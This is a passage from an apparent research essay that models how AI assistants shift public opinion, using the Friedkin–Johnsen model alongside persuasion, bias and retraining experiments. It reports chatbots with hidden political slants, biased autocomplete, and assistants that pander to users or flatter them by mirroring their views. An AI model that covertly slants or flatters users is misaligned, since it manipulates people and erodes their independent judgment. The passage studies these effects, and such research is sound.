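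Wise and colleagues also report that some people moved away from a chatbot whose values clashed with their own. If this backfire effect were common, it would be a serious problem for the Friedkin–Johnsen model, in which influence weights cannot be negative. The evidence for it is weak, however. About a third of conservatives raised their preferred spending after talking to the chatbot that favoured cuts, but so did a quarter of those who talked to the neutral chatbot. With 35 people in each group, the difference is only three people. Among liberals, 11 per cent lowered their preferred spending after talking to the chatbot that favoured increases, compared with 13 per cent after the neutral one.

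### Models with a hidden slant

A slanted assistant can influence people without arguing with them. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) gave 299 Americans, half Democrats and half Republicans, a chatbot to help them with two tasks. Unknown to the participants, it had a liberal slant, a conservative slant or none.

In the first task, participants used the chatbot to learn about obscure political topics such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to dissolve. They mostly treated it as a search engine, with about 81 per cent beginning by asking what the topic was and only about 6 per cent asking for the model's opinion. Even so, on topics that conservatives usually support, Democrats moved in a conservative direction with the conservative model and in a liberal direction with the liberal one, relative to Democrats who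 used the neutral model. On topics that liberals usually support, the conservative model lowered support in both parties, but the liberal model had no more effect than the neutral one. The neutral model also moved people in a liberal direction, so a model without partisan instructions is not necessarily in the middle.

In the second task, participants acted as a city's mayor and divided money among public safety, education, veterans and welfare. Almost half asked the chatbot for its opinion. Democrats who used the conservative model cut education's share of the budget by 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' share by 5.5. Republicans who used the liberal model cut public safety's share by 6.6 points and raised education's by 5.0. All four changes differed significantly from those of people who used the neutral model. The changes are hard to convert into a pull without knowing which allocation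 each model favoured. The researchers used GPT-3.5, an old model, so newer ones might have a different effect.

Slanted writing suggestions can also have a large effect. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues, *Science Advances*, March 2026) describes two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people. Participants wrote short essays on questions such as whether the death penalty should be illegal. Some wrote alone, while others had an AI that suggested ways to continue their sentences that favoured one side. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, those with the biased AI ended up almost half a point closer to its position, on a scale from 1 to 5, than those without it. The shift also occurred among people who accepted none of the suggestions. About three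 quarters of those who had the AI's help called its suggestions reasonable and balanced.

A half-point shift equals 12.5 points on a 100-point scale, about as large as the largest effects from models told to persuade. AI writing tools can therefore change the writer's own opinion as well as what readers perceive, but the equation for edited messages includes only the effect on readers.

The table converts these results into pulls. The gaps are assumptions, except the figure of 100 for Wise and colleagues, which comes from comparing opposing chatbots.

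| Experiment | Effect, points out of 100 | Assumed gap | Pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, all participants | 9.4 | 50 | 0.19 |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, participants who initially disagreed | 15.2 | 75 | 0.20 |
| Lin and colleagues, likely Trump voters | 3.9 | 85 | 0.05 |
| Wise and colleagues, opposing chatbots | 8.9 | 100 | 0.09 |
| Autocomplete, as reported by Science News | about 12 | 50 | 0.24 |

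The pull varies by a factor of five, so no single AI weight fits every question. The lowest value comes from a contest between two famous politicians, about whom most voters already had firm views. The pull is the product of (1 − λ) and a, and these experiments cannot measure the two factors separately, so a low pull could mean that people pay little attention to the chatbot (low a) or that they are stubborn about everything they hear (high λ).

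### Whether warnings helped

Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that in the autocomplete experiments, warning participants about the AI's bias before or after they wrote did not stop their opinions from shifting. In Fisher and colleagues' study, people who noticed the bias changed their opinions as much as those who didn't, although people who said they knew more about AI changed theirs slightly less. These comparisons are less reliable because the researchers could not randomly assign who noticed the bias.

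Newer work on conversations is more encouraging. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) describes studies in which a general warning gave some protection to participants randomly chosen to read it before talking to a model that tried to change their views. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to correct misconceptions about economics over three exchanges. It was less persuasive when people thought it was politically biased.

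The difference may lie in who writes the argument. People can discount what a chatbot tells them once they have reason to distrust it. In the autocomplete experiments, participants wrote the argument themselves, which the researchers believe is why their opinions changed. In the model, a warning that works reduces the AI weight a.

### Ordinary assistants

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) reports the best experiment on assistants that were not told to persuade. In it, 4,088 Americans each talked to one of six popular models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three quarters discussed policy proposals on subjects such as taxes, climate, voting rules and chatbots, treating the model as a discussion partner. The rest, a control group, talked to the model about travel. The policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average.

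About 44 per cent of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. On questions about American politics, the average person's answer changed by 0.94 points on a scale from 0 to 10. This is equivalent to 9.4 points out of 100, the same number as in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, but here it is the average size of individual changes in either direction. It also includes the small random differences that appear whenever people answer a question twice, so the net effect on the average opinion must be smaller. Hewitt and colleagues describe the shifts as modest compared with those from models told to persuade.

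The direction of the net shifts tended to match the results of earlier deliberative polls, in which a representative group of citizens reads balanced material, questions experts and discusses the same proposals. The control group showed no such match. Hewitt and colleagues take this as a sign that the assistants' influence is broadly desirable. The match at least suggests that ordinary assistants push average opinion in consistent directions, perhaps because they supply some of the same facts and arguments as a deliberative poll.

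The six models also did not differ significantly overall, even though participants liked some much more than others. This supports treating several assistants as one participant with one position on each question, at least for now.

The fixed-assistant model fits the change in the spread of opinions less well. A single fixed position should narrow the spread or leave it unchanged, but the spread of opinions on American politics increased slightly, by 0.11 points on the same scale, whereas it fell by 0.13 in the deliberative polls. The increase was not significantly larger than in the control group (p = 0.07), so it may be partly noise. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the assistants may have told users what they wanted to hear, in which case the position would have varied from user to user.

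Other experiments on ordinary use have measured knowledge rather than opinion. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) describes trials in which 2,858 people researched political issues with either a chatbot or a search engine. Belief in true statements rose and belief in false ones fell, and the changes were almost exactly the same in both groups. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* reports that this held on all four issues tested, even when the chatbots had instructions to be more persuasive.

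In the closest thing to a field study, Ash, Galletta and Opocher surveyed California voters three times in the weeks around the November 2024 election. They randomly gave voters either an ordinary digital version of the official guide to that year's referendums or BallotBot, a chatbot they had built that drew on the guide. Voters given BallotBot answered in-depth questions better and were less overconfident.

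People can learn accurate information from an assistant and still have their opinions shifted, because the assistant can choose true facts that favour one side. Most of the claims in the persuasion experiments were true. But if someone would have learned the same facts from a search engine, the assistant may have a large weight in the model and still make little difference to their opinion.

### How often people ask, and how long it lasts

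Many people now ask AI about politics, but most don't do it often. Luettgau and colleagues found that 13 per cent of eligible British voters had used a chatbot to seek political information before the 2024 election. That was 32 per cent of chatbot users, which implies that about two in five voters used chatbots at all. In the United States, an AP-NORC poll from October 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, found that 21 per cent of adults had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue before the midterm elections.

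Few political conversations with AI resemble a persuasion experiment. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) analysed such conversations and found that information seeking, writing and document processing made up 89.5 per cent of what users wrote. The paper counts dealing with taxes, courts and public services as political, so much of this is paperwork. But information seeking also includes questions like "What is covenant marriage?", and Fisher and colleagues showed that a slanted answer to such a question can shift people's opinions.

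In the persuasion experiments, the effect of a conversation faded but did not disappear. In Hackenburg and colleagues' first study, 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. For the *Nature* study, a referee notes in the published review file, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), that about a third of the effect remained more than a month later.

We can estimate the length of the model's rounds from these figures. If an effect decays at a constant rate and 39 per cent is left after a month, its total over time equals that of a full-sized effect that lasts 1.06 months and then vanishes. In the basic Friedkin–Johnsen rule, a person's own last opinion has no weight, so the direct effect of one conversation lasts exactly one round. Matching the two totals makes a round about a month long.

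It is also possible that part of the effect fades within days and the rest is permanent. A single follow-up survey can't rule this out. In that case, the permanent part would be a change in people's innate opinions, and repeated conversations would keep adding to it.

### A low and a high estimate

If each round lasts a month, the average pull on the population is the share of people who discuss a question with an assistant, times the number of conversations each of them has per month, times the pull of one conversation. If everyone listens equally to everyone else, this average can be used directly in the AI share formula. The table shows two cases, meant as illustrations rather than forecasts, with a stubbornness of 0.3 and an assistant whose position is 0.2 above the average innate opinion.

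| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| People who discuss the question with an assistant | 13% | 50% |
| Conversations about it per user | one a year | one a month |
| Pull of one conversation | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| Average pull per month | 0.0005 | 0.095 |
| Average AI weight | 0.0008 | 0.14 |
| AI share | 0.2% | 24% |
| Rise in average opinion, points out of 100 | 0.04 | 4.8 |

The high estimate is more than a hundred times the low one. Most of the difference comes from how often people talk to an assistant about the question, which is also the input with the least data. Surveys record whether people have used AI for politics, but not how often they return to the same subject.

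The base case is much closer to the high estimate. With a pull of 0.10 per conversation, 35 per cent of the population would have to discuss the question with an assistant every month. That looks too high for most political questions, though perhaps not for one that dominates an election campaign. The high estimate also assumes that an assistant with a mild lean has as much pull as a model told to argue its case, and that people would keep having such conversations by choice. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025) reports that Hackenburg and colleagues themselves doubt the second assumption, because the long, information-heavy conversations that persuade best may be the hardest to achieve in real life.

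Both estimates would be higher if they included AI summaries in search results and AI editing of other people's posts. Permanent effects would also raise them. If 39 per cent of each conversation's effect were permanent, the permanent changes alone would close about a third of the gap between public opinion and the assistant's position within a year in the high case, and the gap would keep closing afterwards. In the low case, they would close about a quarter of one per cent of the gap within a year.

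The AI share also depends on stubbornness, which these experiments do not measure. In the high case, with the same average pull, the share would be 49 per cent if stubbornness were 0.1 instead of 0.3, and 16 per cent if it were 0.5.

Even a correct forecast of opinion would not be enough to predict what people will do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 people, in which AI persuaded participants to sign real petitions and give money to charity. But its effects on attitudes did not predict its effects on behaviour. Giving people more information helped change their attitudes, though there was no sign that it helped change what they did.

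### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have measured how far an assistant's influence spreads from users to people who do not use it. This is a large gap, because in the base case about two thirds of the AI share comes through other people. In the high estimate, the conversations directly contribute 1.9 points, and people influencing one another contribute the other 2.9.

In the model, an opinion influences others equally whatever its source. But someone who has moved five points after a chat with an assistant may never mention it, and then the true spread is smaller than the model predicts. If they repeat the facts they learned to everyone they meet, it could be larger.

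Researchers could adapt the small-group experiments of Friedkin and colleagues to measure how much an assistant's influence spreads from its user to other people. One member of each group of four would talk to an assistant beforehand, about the question in the treatment groups and about travel in the control groups. All the groups would then discuss the question as usual, and researchers would compare the opinions of the other three members between the treatment and control groups.

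## Where fixed influence fails: assistants that respond to each user

The calculations so far give an AI assistant one position on each question and a fixed share of each person's attention. Real assistants write a new answer for each user, often after the user has revealed what they think, and people trust some answers more than others. The Friedkin–Johnsen model also reduces each opinion to a single number, which leaves out how sure people are of it and why they hold it.

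It is easy to add a position that depends on the user to the equations, but harder to add weights that change or opinions that need more than one number.

### An assistant that mirrors its users

*AI Pandering* (2026), an audit of ChatGPT and Grok, shows how much an assistant's position can vary. Language models played users with different politics and discussed immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety with the two chatbots. The simulated users never stated their ideology, but the chatbots still moved towards the user's initial view in 60 to 90 per cent of conversations. They also recommended different news sources to different users and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts. They adapted most to users with extreme views.

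An assistant may not need the current conversation to adapt to a user. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (Karadal and Keküllüoğlu, 2025) examines how ChatGPT's answers depend on the political views it has inferred about a user, regardless of the chat session.

We can represent this adaptation by replacing the assistant's position ν with

(1 − r)ν + r x_i

where r is the mirroring rate. At r = 0, everyone gets the same position. At r = 1, each user gets their own view back. With r = 0.8 and ν = 0.7, a user at 0.2 hears 0.30 and a user at 0.8 hears 0.78.

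If everyone has the same stubbornness and AI weight, and influence between people is symmetric, the average position that users hear is (1 − r)ν + r x̄. Mirroring therefore has the same effect on the average opinion as the earlier assistant that moved partway toward public opinion, with κ = 1 − r. The average shifts as if the AI weight were a(1 − r) instead of a.

In the base case (λ = 0.3, a = 0.05, s̄ = 0.5 and ν = 0.7), a mirroring rate of 0.8 reduces the AI's effective weight on average opinion from 0.05 to 0.01. The assistant then raises average opinion by 0.005 instead of 0.021. An assistant that mostly agrees with its users therefore has little effect on the average.

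### A small shift can hide wider disagreement

The effect on disagreement is different. Suppose the population consists of two equal groups, and people give three quarters of their attention to their own group and a quarter to the other. If the groups differ by some amount, the views their members hear from other people differ by half as much. Call this surviving fraction q, so that here q = 0.5. If D is the difference between the groups' innate opinions and d is the difference at equilibrium, then

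d = λD + (1 − λ)[(1 − a)q d + a r d]

which gives

d/D = λ / (1 − (1 − λ)[(1 − a)q + a r])

The assistant's own position, ν, no longer appears because both groups hear the same one. The table uses the base case with innate opinions of 0.2 in one group and 0.8 in the other.

| | Average opinion | Group that starts at 0.2 | Group that starts at 0.8 | Part of the innate difference that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
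| No assistant | 0.500 | 0.362 | 0.638 | 0.462 |
| Fixed assistant (r = 0) | 0.521 | 0.386 | 0.656 | 0.449 |
| r = 0.5 | 0.511 | 0.373 | 0.649 | 0.462 |
| r = 0.8 | 0.505 | 0.364 | 0.645 | 0.469 |
| r = 1 | 0.500 | 0.358 | 0.642 | 0.474 |

Compared with having no assistant, the fixed assistant brings the groups slightly closer together, while the assistant with r = 0.8 leaves them slightly further apart. A poll that reported only the average opinion would show the second assistant having a quarter of the first one's effect, but would not show the wider gap between the groups.

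Disagreement increases by less than 2 per cent here. With the previous section's high estimate of the AI weight, 0.14, it would increase by about 5 per cent.

When people shift attention from each other to the assistant, disagreement grows if the assistant reflects back a larger fraction of their difference in opinion (r) than other people do (q). In a well-mixed population, q is close to zero, so almost any mirroring by the assistant makes people disagree more. If two camps hardly talk to each other and q is 0.9, an assistant with r = 0.8 brings them slightly closer, because it agrees with them less than their friends do.

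This comparison assumes that time with the assistant replaces time with other people. If the assistant instead proportionally reduces all other weights, including the person's attachment to their innate opinion, disagreement grows only when r is above 1. Which assumption is better depends on what people would have done without the assistant. For personal advice, they might have asked a friend. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did. But many people with a question about pension policy would have asked nobody.

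### When the assistant exaggerates

With a mirroring rate above 1, the assistant goes beyond the user's view, away from its own position. For example, if ν = 0.5 and r = 1.5, a user at 0.6 hears 0.65. Such an assistant widens disagreement further. It also pushes the average away from ν, because a(1 − r) is negative.

There is a limit beyond which the model no longer settles. If everyone's opinion is off equilibrium by the same amount, one round multiplies that amount by (1 − λ)[(1 − a) + a r]. This factor must be below 1, which requires

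a(r − 1) < λ/(1 − λ)

In the base case, the condition holds for any r below about 9.6. An assistant would have to exaggerate differences almost tenfold before opinions became unstable, which seems unlikely. But with stubbornness of 0.1 and an AI weight of 0.14, the limit falls to about 1.8. Above the limit, opinions drift towards the ends of the scale, where the linear equations stop applying.

### How far a chatbot gives way

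The best available measurement of mirroring comes from *Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues, 2025), which studied influence in both directions. The study assigned each of 266 American adults one of 50 controversial topics, such as whether parents should track their children by GPS. Two groups debated a GPT-4o chatbot for at least ten minutes. The chatbot was instructed to argue against each participant's initial opinion, and in the second group it was also given the participant's demographic details, personality traits and previously stated views. The control group read a static opposing statement and could search the web.

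In the standard group, the chatbot started 3.46 steps from the participant on a five-point scale and moved 1.19 steps on average. If all that movement was towards the participant, r was about 0.34 by the end of the conversation. The personalised chatbot started 3.54 steps away and moved 1.48, so r was about 0.42 under the same assumption.

These numbers are rough. The chatbots had instructions to disagree, so an assistant without such instructions might give way more easily. But r measures the chatbot's position at the end of the conversation, and the chatbot had probably moved less for most of it. The participants noticed only part of the change.

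Jiang and colleagues conclude that human opinions barely shifted. People who talked to the standard chatbot changed their answers by an average of 0.87 steps, compared with 0.75 in the control group, and the difference was not significant. But the control group also read an opposing argument, so this comparison measures what conversation adds to a written statement, not whether the chatbot influenced anyone. The study also counted changes in either direction, so these figures include random differences between answers, as does the average change in DeliberationBench.

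The distance between participant and chatbot is a better indication. It shrank by 1.75 steps in the standard group, and the chatbot's own movement can explain at most 1.19 of those. Participants must therefore have moved at least 0.56 steps towards the chatbot on average, which is 16 per cent of the initial distance and similar to the pull in the larger persuasion experiments. The chatbot still moved people even though it gave up about a third of its position.

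Personalisation could increase both an assistant's AI weight, a, and its mirroring rate, r. Average opinion depends on a(1 − r), so with these estimates of r, the personalised chatbot would need an AI weight about 13 per cent higher than the standard one's to have the same effect on average opinion.

### Does agreement make people more extreme?

Researchers call flattery or undue agreement by an AI "sycophancy". In the model, a sycophantic assistant with r up to 1 can weaken the influence of other people's views, but a conversation with it should not by itself make anyone more extreme. Experiments suggest that such conversations sometimes do make people more extreme.

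Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 3,285 people for *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. Hedrih (2026) describes the design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*. In the first experiment, participants discussed gun control with GPT-4o, which either had no special instructions, validated their views or challenged them. A control group talked to it about cats and dogs. The second used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

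Sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while chatbots that challenged people had the opposite effect. When the third experiment tested one-sided facts and validation separately, the facts accounted for most of the increase in extremity, and validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. People also saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the ones that challenged them as highly biased.

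A chatbot that supplies only facts supporting the user's side may behave as if r were above 1. It gives someone mildly in favour of gun control several new arguments for it and none against, so its answer favours gun control more than the user did. Loss of contact with moderate friends can't explain the result, because the control group also spent the time talking to a chatbot.

Ordinary assistants may have a different effect. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 Americans a series of decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money, how much to give to a stranger and whether to support a policy that raises both incomes and inflation. Participants first indicated which way they were leaning, then either decided at once or talked to a chatbot for about three minutes. One version of the chatbot imitated consumer products, and another had an extra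 instruction to help people feel confident in their leaning.

The ordinary version was already sycophantic, since about 62 per cent of the considerations it raised supported the user's initial leaning. Without a chatbot, people who leaned in opposite directions made choices about 1.03 standard deviations apart. Talking to the ordinary version still reduced this difference by 0.22. The more sycophantic version raised supporting considerations 77 per cent of the time and had no significant effect on the difference.

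Both results fit a simple extension of the pull from the previous section. If a conversation with pull p moves someone towards (1 − r)ν + r x_i, it reduces their distance from ν by a fraction p(1 − r), and the difference between two groups by the same fraction. That fraction was about 0.21 for the ordinary chatbot and 0.03 for the more sycophantic one. As long as r is below 1, even a rather agreeable assistant brings people closer together in a single conversation, because it still tells both sides some of the same things.

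This is consistent with the earlier result that mirroring can widen disagreement, because the two results have different baselines. Conlon and Schwardmann compared a conversation with an assistant to no conversation, whereas the baseline in the equilibrium calculation is a conversation with other people.

Of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82 per cent had wrongly expected the chatbot to push people further apart. The decisions in the study were not typical of politics. Some had correct answers, which gives an assistant an obvious position to pull everyone towards, but the effect was no smaller for moral or subjective decisions.

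The two studies agree that more sycophancy moves people toward disagreement, but they differ on what an ordinary assistant does. Conlon and Schwardmann report that Rathje and colleagues found no effect of standard models on political attitudes, which would fit a mirroring rate close to 1, a weak pull, or both. If the slight rise in the spread of opinions in DeliberationBench was real and came from the conversations, r would have to be above 1.

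### Chatbots that always agree or always disagree

Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested more extreme behaviour in a smaller experiment, reported in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*. They had 83 students discuss whether economic growth helps environmental protection. Of the three GPT-3.5 chatbots, one opposed whatever the student argued, one always agreed, and one gave an argument on each side.

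| Chatbot | Students who changed their stance | Average trust, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Opposing | 16 of 27 (59%) | 4.56 |
| Agreeing | 9 of 27 (33%) | 5.17 |
| Balanced | 9 of 29 (31%) | 5.49 |

A chatbot that always opposes its user has a negative mirroring rate r. With ν = 0.5 and r = −1, it responds to a user whose view is 0.8 by expressing a view of 0.2. The model predicts that this chatbot moves people twice as far as a balanced chatbot with the same AI weight, and that a perfect mirror does not move them at all.

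The results fit the first prediction fairly well and the second less clearly. A third of students changed their stance after talking to the agreeing chatbot, counting moves from agreement to "not sure" as changes. But the study had no group without a chatbot, so perhaps a third would have changed anyway. The opposing chatbot differed significantly from the balanced one but not from the agreeing one. The study also covered only one topic, with about 27 students per group, so chance could have had a large effect on the results.

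Afterwards, each student discussed the topic with a member of the research team who posed as another participant and initially disagreed. Students who had used the agreeing chatbot expressed agreement in 49 per cent of their exchanges, compared with 31 per cent for those who had used the opposing one. This is some evidence that a chatbot can affect later conversations between people. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, a chatbot could do this only by changing someone's opinion, but in this study it may also have changed how willing students were to agree with another person.

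### Weights that depend on the person and the argument

The students trusted the opposing chatbot least and changed their minds most after talking to it, so a reported trust score is a poor substitute for the AI weight. Trust may still affect the weight, since the opposing chatbot might have changed even more minds if students had trusted it more. The earlier finding that ChatGPT became less persuasive when people thought it was politically biased supports this.

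The weight can also change within a conversation, depending on the argument. Jiang and colleagues studied the 73 participants who changed their opinions after debating a chatbot. When the chatbot asked them to think about real organisations or sources, their stance shifted in the next message 83 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for logical arguments. These figures exclude people who did not change their minds, and an argument that works on one person may fail on another.

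An assistant can use this without changing its position. To build support for a carbon tax, for example, it could talk about the climate to one user, government revenue to another and energy independence to a third. All three hear the same ν, so the mirroring rate is zero, but the assistant has chosen the argument to which each user gives the most weight. A single value of a can describe the average result, but it can't predict what happens when the assistant gets better at choosing arguments, or which users would be most affected. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, tailoring added less than half a point to the effect on average, so this may be a minor problem for now.

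Users also choose their assistants. Rathje and colleagues found that people consistently preferred sycophantic chatbots to ones that challenged them. If people pick assistants that share their views, the population experiences mirroring even if no assistant adapts to its users. Suppose people with opinions at 0.2 use an assistant with a fixed position of 0.3, and people at 0.8 use one fixed at 0.7. Their opinions differ by 0.6 and the positions they hear differ by 0.4, so the mirroring rate is 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67.

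However, people seem to want agreement only up to a point. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, participants found the more sycophantic version less useful and enjoyable than the ordinary one. The researchers also sent the same opening messages to 54 other models and found no clear trend towards more sycophancy over time.

Heavy use could change the weights between people too. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying Over Time* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues) reports five studies with 3,075 people, one of them lasting three weeks, in which sycophantic AI changed how people approached their closest relationships. If someone starts going to an assistant instead of a friend, their AI weight rises and the friend's influence weight falls, but the ordinary model has no equation for that change.

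### What one number leaves out

In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, every new opinion is an average of existing ones, so nobody can end up outside the range formed by people's innate opinions and the assistant's position. The same limit applies with mirroring if r is between 0 and 1.

Averaging is reasonable for compromise but often wrong for learning. Suppose two people each put the chance that a policy will work at 0.7. Both started from 0.5, and each has seen an independent piece of evidence. If they share that evidence, they should both end up at about 0.84. The averaging rule leaves them at 0.7 because it uses only their conclusions, not the evidence behind them.

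*Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (Pokharel and Dantu, 2026) reports that opinions left this range in discussions between language models. Three copies of a model repeatedly revised their diagnoses of a disease after reading each other's answers. The probability they gave to the correct disease sometimes rose above the highest starting value among the three. For Llama 3.1 70B, the researchers could explain much of this by assuming that each copy had a hidden anchor different from its first answer. For another model, gpt-oss-20b, ordinary averaging predicted new discussions better. No people took part, so the study shows that opinions can leave the range during discussion, but not how often this happens with human users.

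An assistant could easily take people outside the range. Someone at 0.8 might ask about a policy and get an answer that is mildly favourable overall, at 0.7. In the model, this answer would lower their opinion slightly. But if it contains a strong argument they had never heard, their opinion may rise to 0.9. We could describe this by giving the assistant a position ν above 0.9 for this user, but then ν would no longer describe the answer's own stance, and we would have to work it out from the effect we wanted to predict.

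The Friedkin–Johnsen model also represents an opinion as a single number, which can be the same for a person who is sure of it and one who has barely thought about it. Stubbornness captures part of this difference, but it stays fixed, whereas the sycophantic chatbots in Rathje and colleagues' experiments made people more certain. United Nations University's *The echo chamber in your pocket* describes a theoretical model in which a user proposes an idea, a sycophantic chatbot affirms it, and the user returns with a bolder version. This cycle can lead even an ideally rational user to become confident in something false. The Friedkin–Johnsen model could represent this only if stubbornness rose every time the chatbot agreed.

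### Lessons from recommender systems

Researchers have studied similar feedback for longer in recommender systems, which choose news or videos for each user based on past behaviour. *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations* (Rossi, Polderman and Frasca, 2019) models one user and a news site. The user's next opinion is a weighted average of their initial view, their current view and the position of the latest article, which is either fully for or fully against. The user is more likely to click on articles they agree with, and the site mostly recommends whichever side has received the higher proportion of clicks.

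Suppose a user starts at 0.2 on Rossi and colleagues' scale from −1 to 1 and gives equal weight to this initial view and the articles. If the site recommends both sides equally often, the user's average opinion settles at 0.1. If it finds that the user prefers favourable articles and recommends them 95 per cent of the time, the average settles at 0.55. The site exaggerates a mild preference because it has only extreme articles to offer. They found that making recommendations more random reduced this effect but also reduced clicks. A chatbot can write a mildly favourable answer for a mildly favourable user, so it does not have to exaggerate in this way.

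A later model, from *The Impact of Recommendation Systems on Opinion Dynamics* (Lanzetti, Dörfler and Pagan, 2023), shows how such a system can change many people's opinions while surveys show almost no change. It gives each member of a large population the same kind of updating rule but allows content with any position, and people don't influence one another. In the simplest case, the system picks a random position for each user at the start and always recommends content with that position.

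Suppose the recommended positions have the same bell-shaped distribution as people's initial opinions. Some users who started in favour get content against, and about as many who started against get content in favour. If initial views make up a tenth of final opinions and recommendations make up the rest, the average stays the same and the spread of opinions shrinks by only 9 per cent, but the typical person's opinion moves by about 1.3 times the original standard deviation. As the weight of initial views approaches zero, the final distribution approaches the original one, even though individuals' opinions have changed.

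A standard opinion poll would miss this effect because it asks a new sample each time, so researchers would need to interview the same people repeatedly. An assistant with one fixed position can't have this effect, since it pulls everyone the same way. But an assistant could have it by giving different users different slants and using its memory to stay consistent with each of them. This is another reason to measure changes in individual opinions, as DeliberationBench did, and not just the change in the average.

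Models with more realistic feeds give less uniform results. *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System and Users' Opinions* (Davidson and Ye, 2025) simulates many users who watch, like or skip content of varying positions. Populations that began fairly neutral became polarised more easily, while those already polarised did not become more polarised. Promoting viral content reduced polarisation, likely in part because it showed different users the same content, much as an assistant with a low mirroring rate gives them the same position.

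*Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (Mariano and Frasca, 2026) studies a recommender that is rewarded for matching users' opinions and penalised for polarising them. When the penalties are strong enough relative to the reward, the design problem is well behaved. When they are too weak, the system that scores best can make opinions unstable. This resembles the limit on a(r − 1), except that their recommender's behaviour follows from its objective, whereas we chose the value of r directly. A developer who trains an assistant to keep users engaged might produce a high mirroring rate without intending to.

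### When fixed weights are good enough

Supporters of the simple model can reply that the fixed weight may be an average over many conversations. An assistant's answers may vary in how persuasive they are and in which way they lean. If this variation is independent of the user's opinion, the expected opinion follows the ordinary Friedkin–Johnsen rule exactly. The AI weight is then the average weight, and ν is the average position, with more persuasive answers counting for more.

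Lanzetti and colleagues also study a case in which the system recommends a new random position every round. A user's average opinion ends up where it would if the system always recommended the average position. With a weight of 0.1 on the initial view, 0.7 on the current view and 0.2 on the recommendation, the user's opinion fluctuates around that average with a standard deviation only 28 per cent as large as that of the recommendations. Random differences between answers therefore make the simple model only slightly less accurate.

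The argument fails when the assistant's weight or position depends on what the user thinks. Suppose half the population is at 0.3 and the other half at 0.7, the assistant's position is 0.7, and people mostly talk to others who share their views. If everyone gives the assistant a weight of 0.05, the first round of conversations raises the average opinion by 0.007. If people at 0.7 give it a weight of 0.08 and people at 0.3 give it 0.02, the average weight is still 0.05, but the average opinion rises by only 0.0028, because the people who trust the assistant most already agree with it.

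Mirroring also depends on the user's opinion, but the fixed-assistant model can still describe the equilibrium if the assistant mirrors all users equally. Moving the term with x_i to the left-hand side of the equilibrium equation and rescaling gives the equation for a fixed assistant, with stubbornness λ/(1 − (1 − λ)a r) and AI weight a(1 − r)/(1 − a r). In the base case with r = 0.8, stubbornness rises from 0.300 to 0.309 and the AI weight falls from 0.05 to about 0.01. A population with a mirroring assistant therefore settles at the same opinions as a slightly more stubborn population with a much weaker fixed assistant. If the assistant mirrors some users more than others, as the audit of ChatGPT and Grok suggests, one pair of values for stubbornness and AI weight no longer fits everyone, though each user could have their own pair if r did not change with their opinion.

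Even when new parameter values make the simple model fit, those values depend on both the people and the assistant. A researcher who fitted the simple model to opinion data from this population would estimate an AI weight of about 0.01 and conclude that the assistant hardly mattered. If the developer then made the assistant less sycophantic by reducing r from 0.8 to 0, without changing its lean, its effect on average opinion would more than quadruple.

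## When the assistant learns from the people it influences

Mirroring happens within a conversation, but an assistant can also follow its users more slowly, through training. People who have talked to an assistant later write posts, articles and messages, and developers may train the next version on some of these. The assistant's position ν then depends partly on opinions that earlier versions influenced.

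### A model of retraining

Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, analyse this loop by adding an AI system to DeGroot's averaging model. They write a(t) for the AI's output, which is not the AI weight, and β_i for the weight that person i gives to it. With the output renamed ν(t) and its weight a_i, the two rules are:

ν(t+1) = ρν(t) + (1 − ρ) Σ_i α_i x_i(t)

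x_i(t+1) = (1 − a_i) Σ_j w_ij x_j(t) + a_i ν(t)

In the first rule, the AI keeps a fraction ρ of its old position and takes the rest from a weighted average of people's current beliefs, so a high ρ means slow retraining. The training weights α_i add to 1 and can be unequal, because some people write more or get more attention online. The AI starts with no position, so its first output is the average, under the same weights, of what people believed before they talked to anyone.

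The second rule includes no innate opinions, so everyone, including the AI, ends up in complete agreement. An assistant with a fixed position could move everyone to that position, but this assistant doesn't have one. The possible harm is that everyone agrees on the wrong answer.

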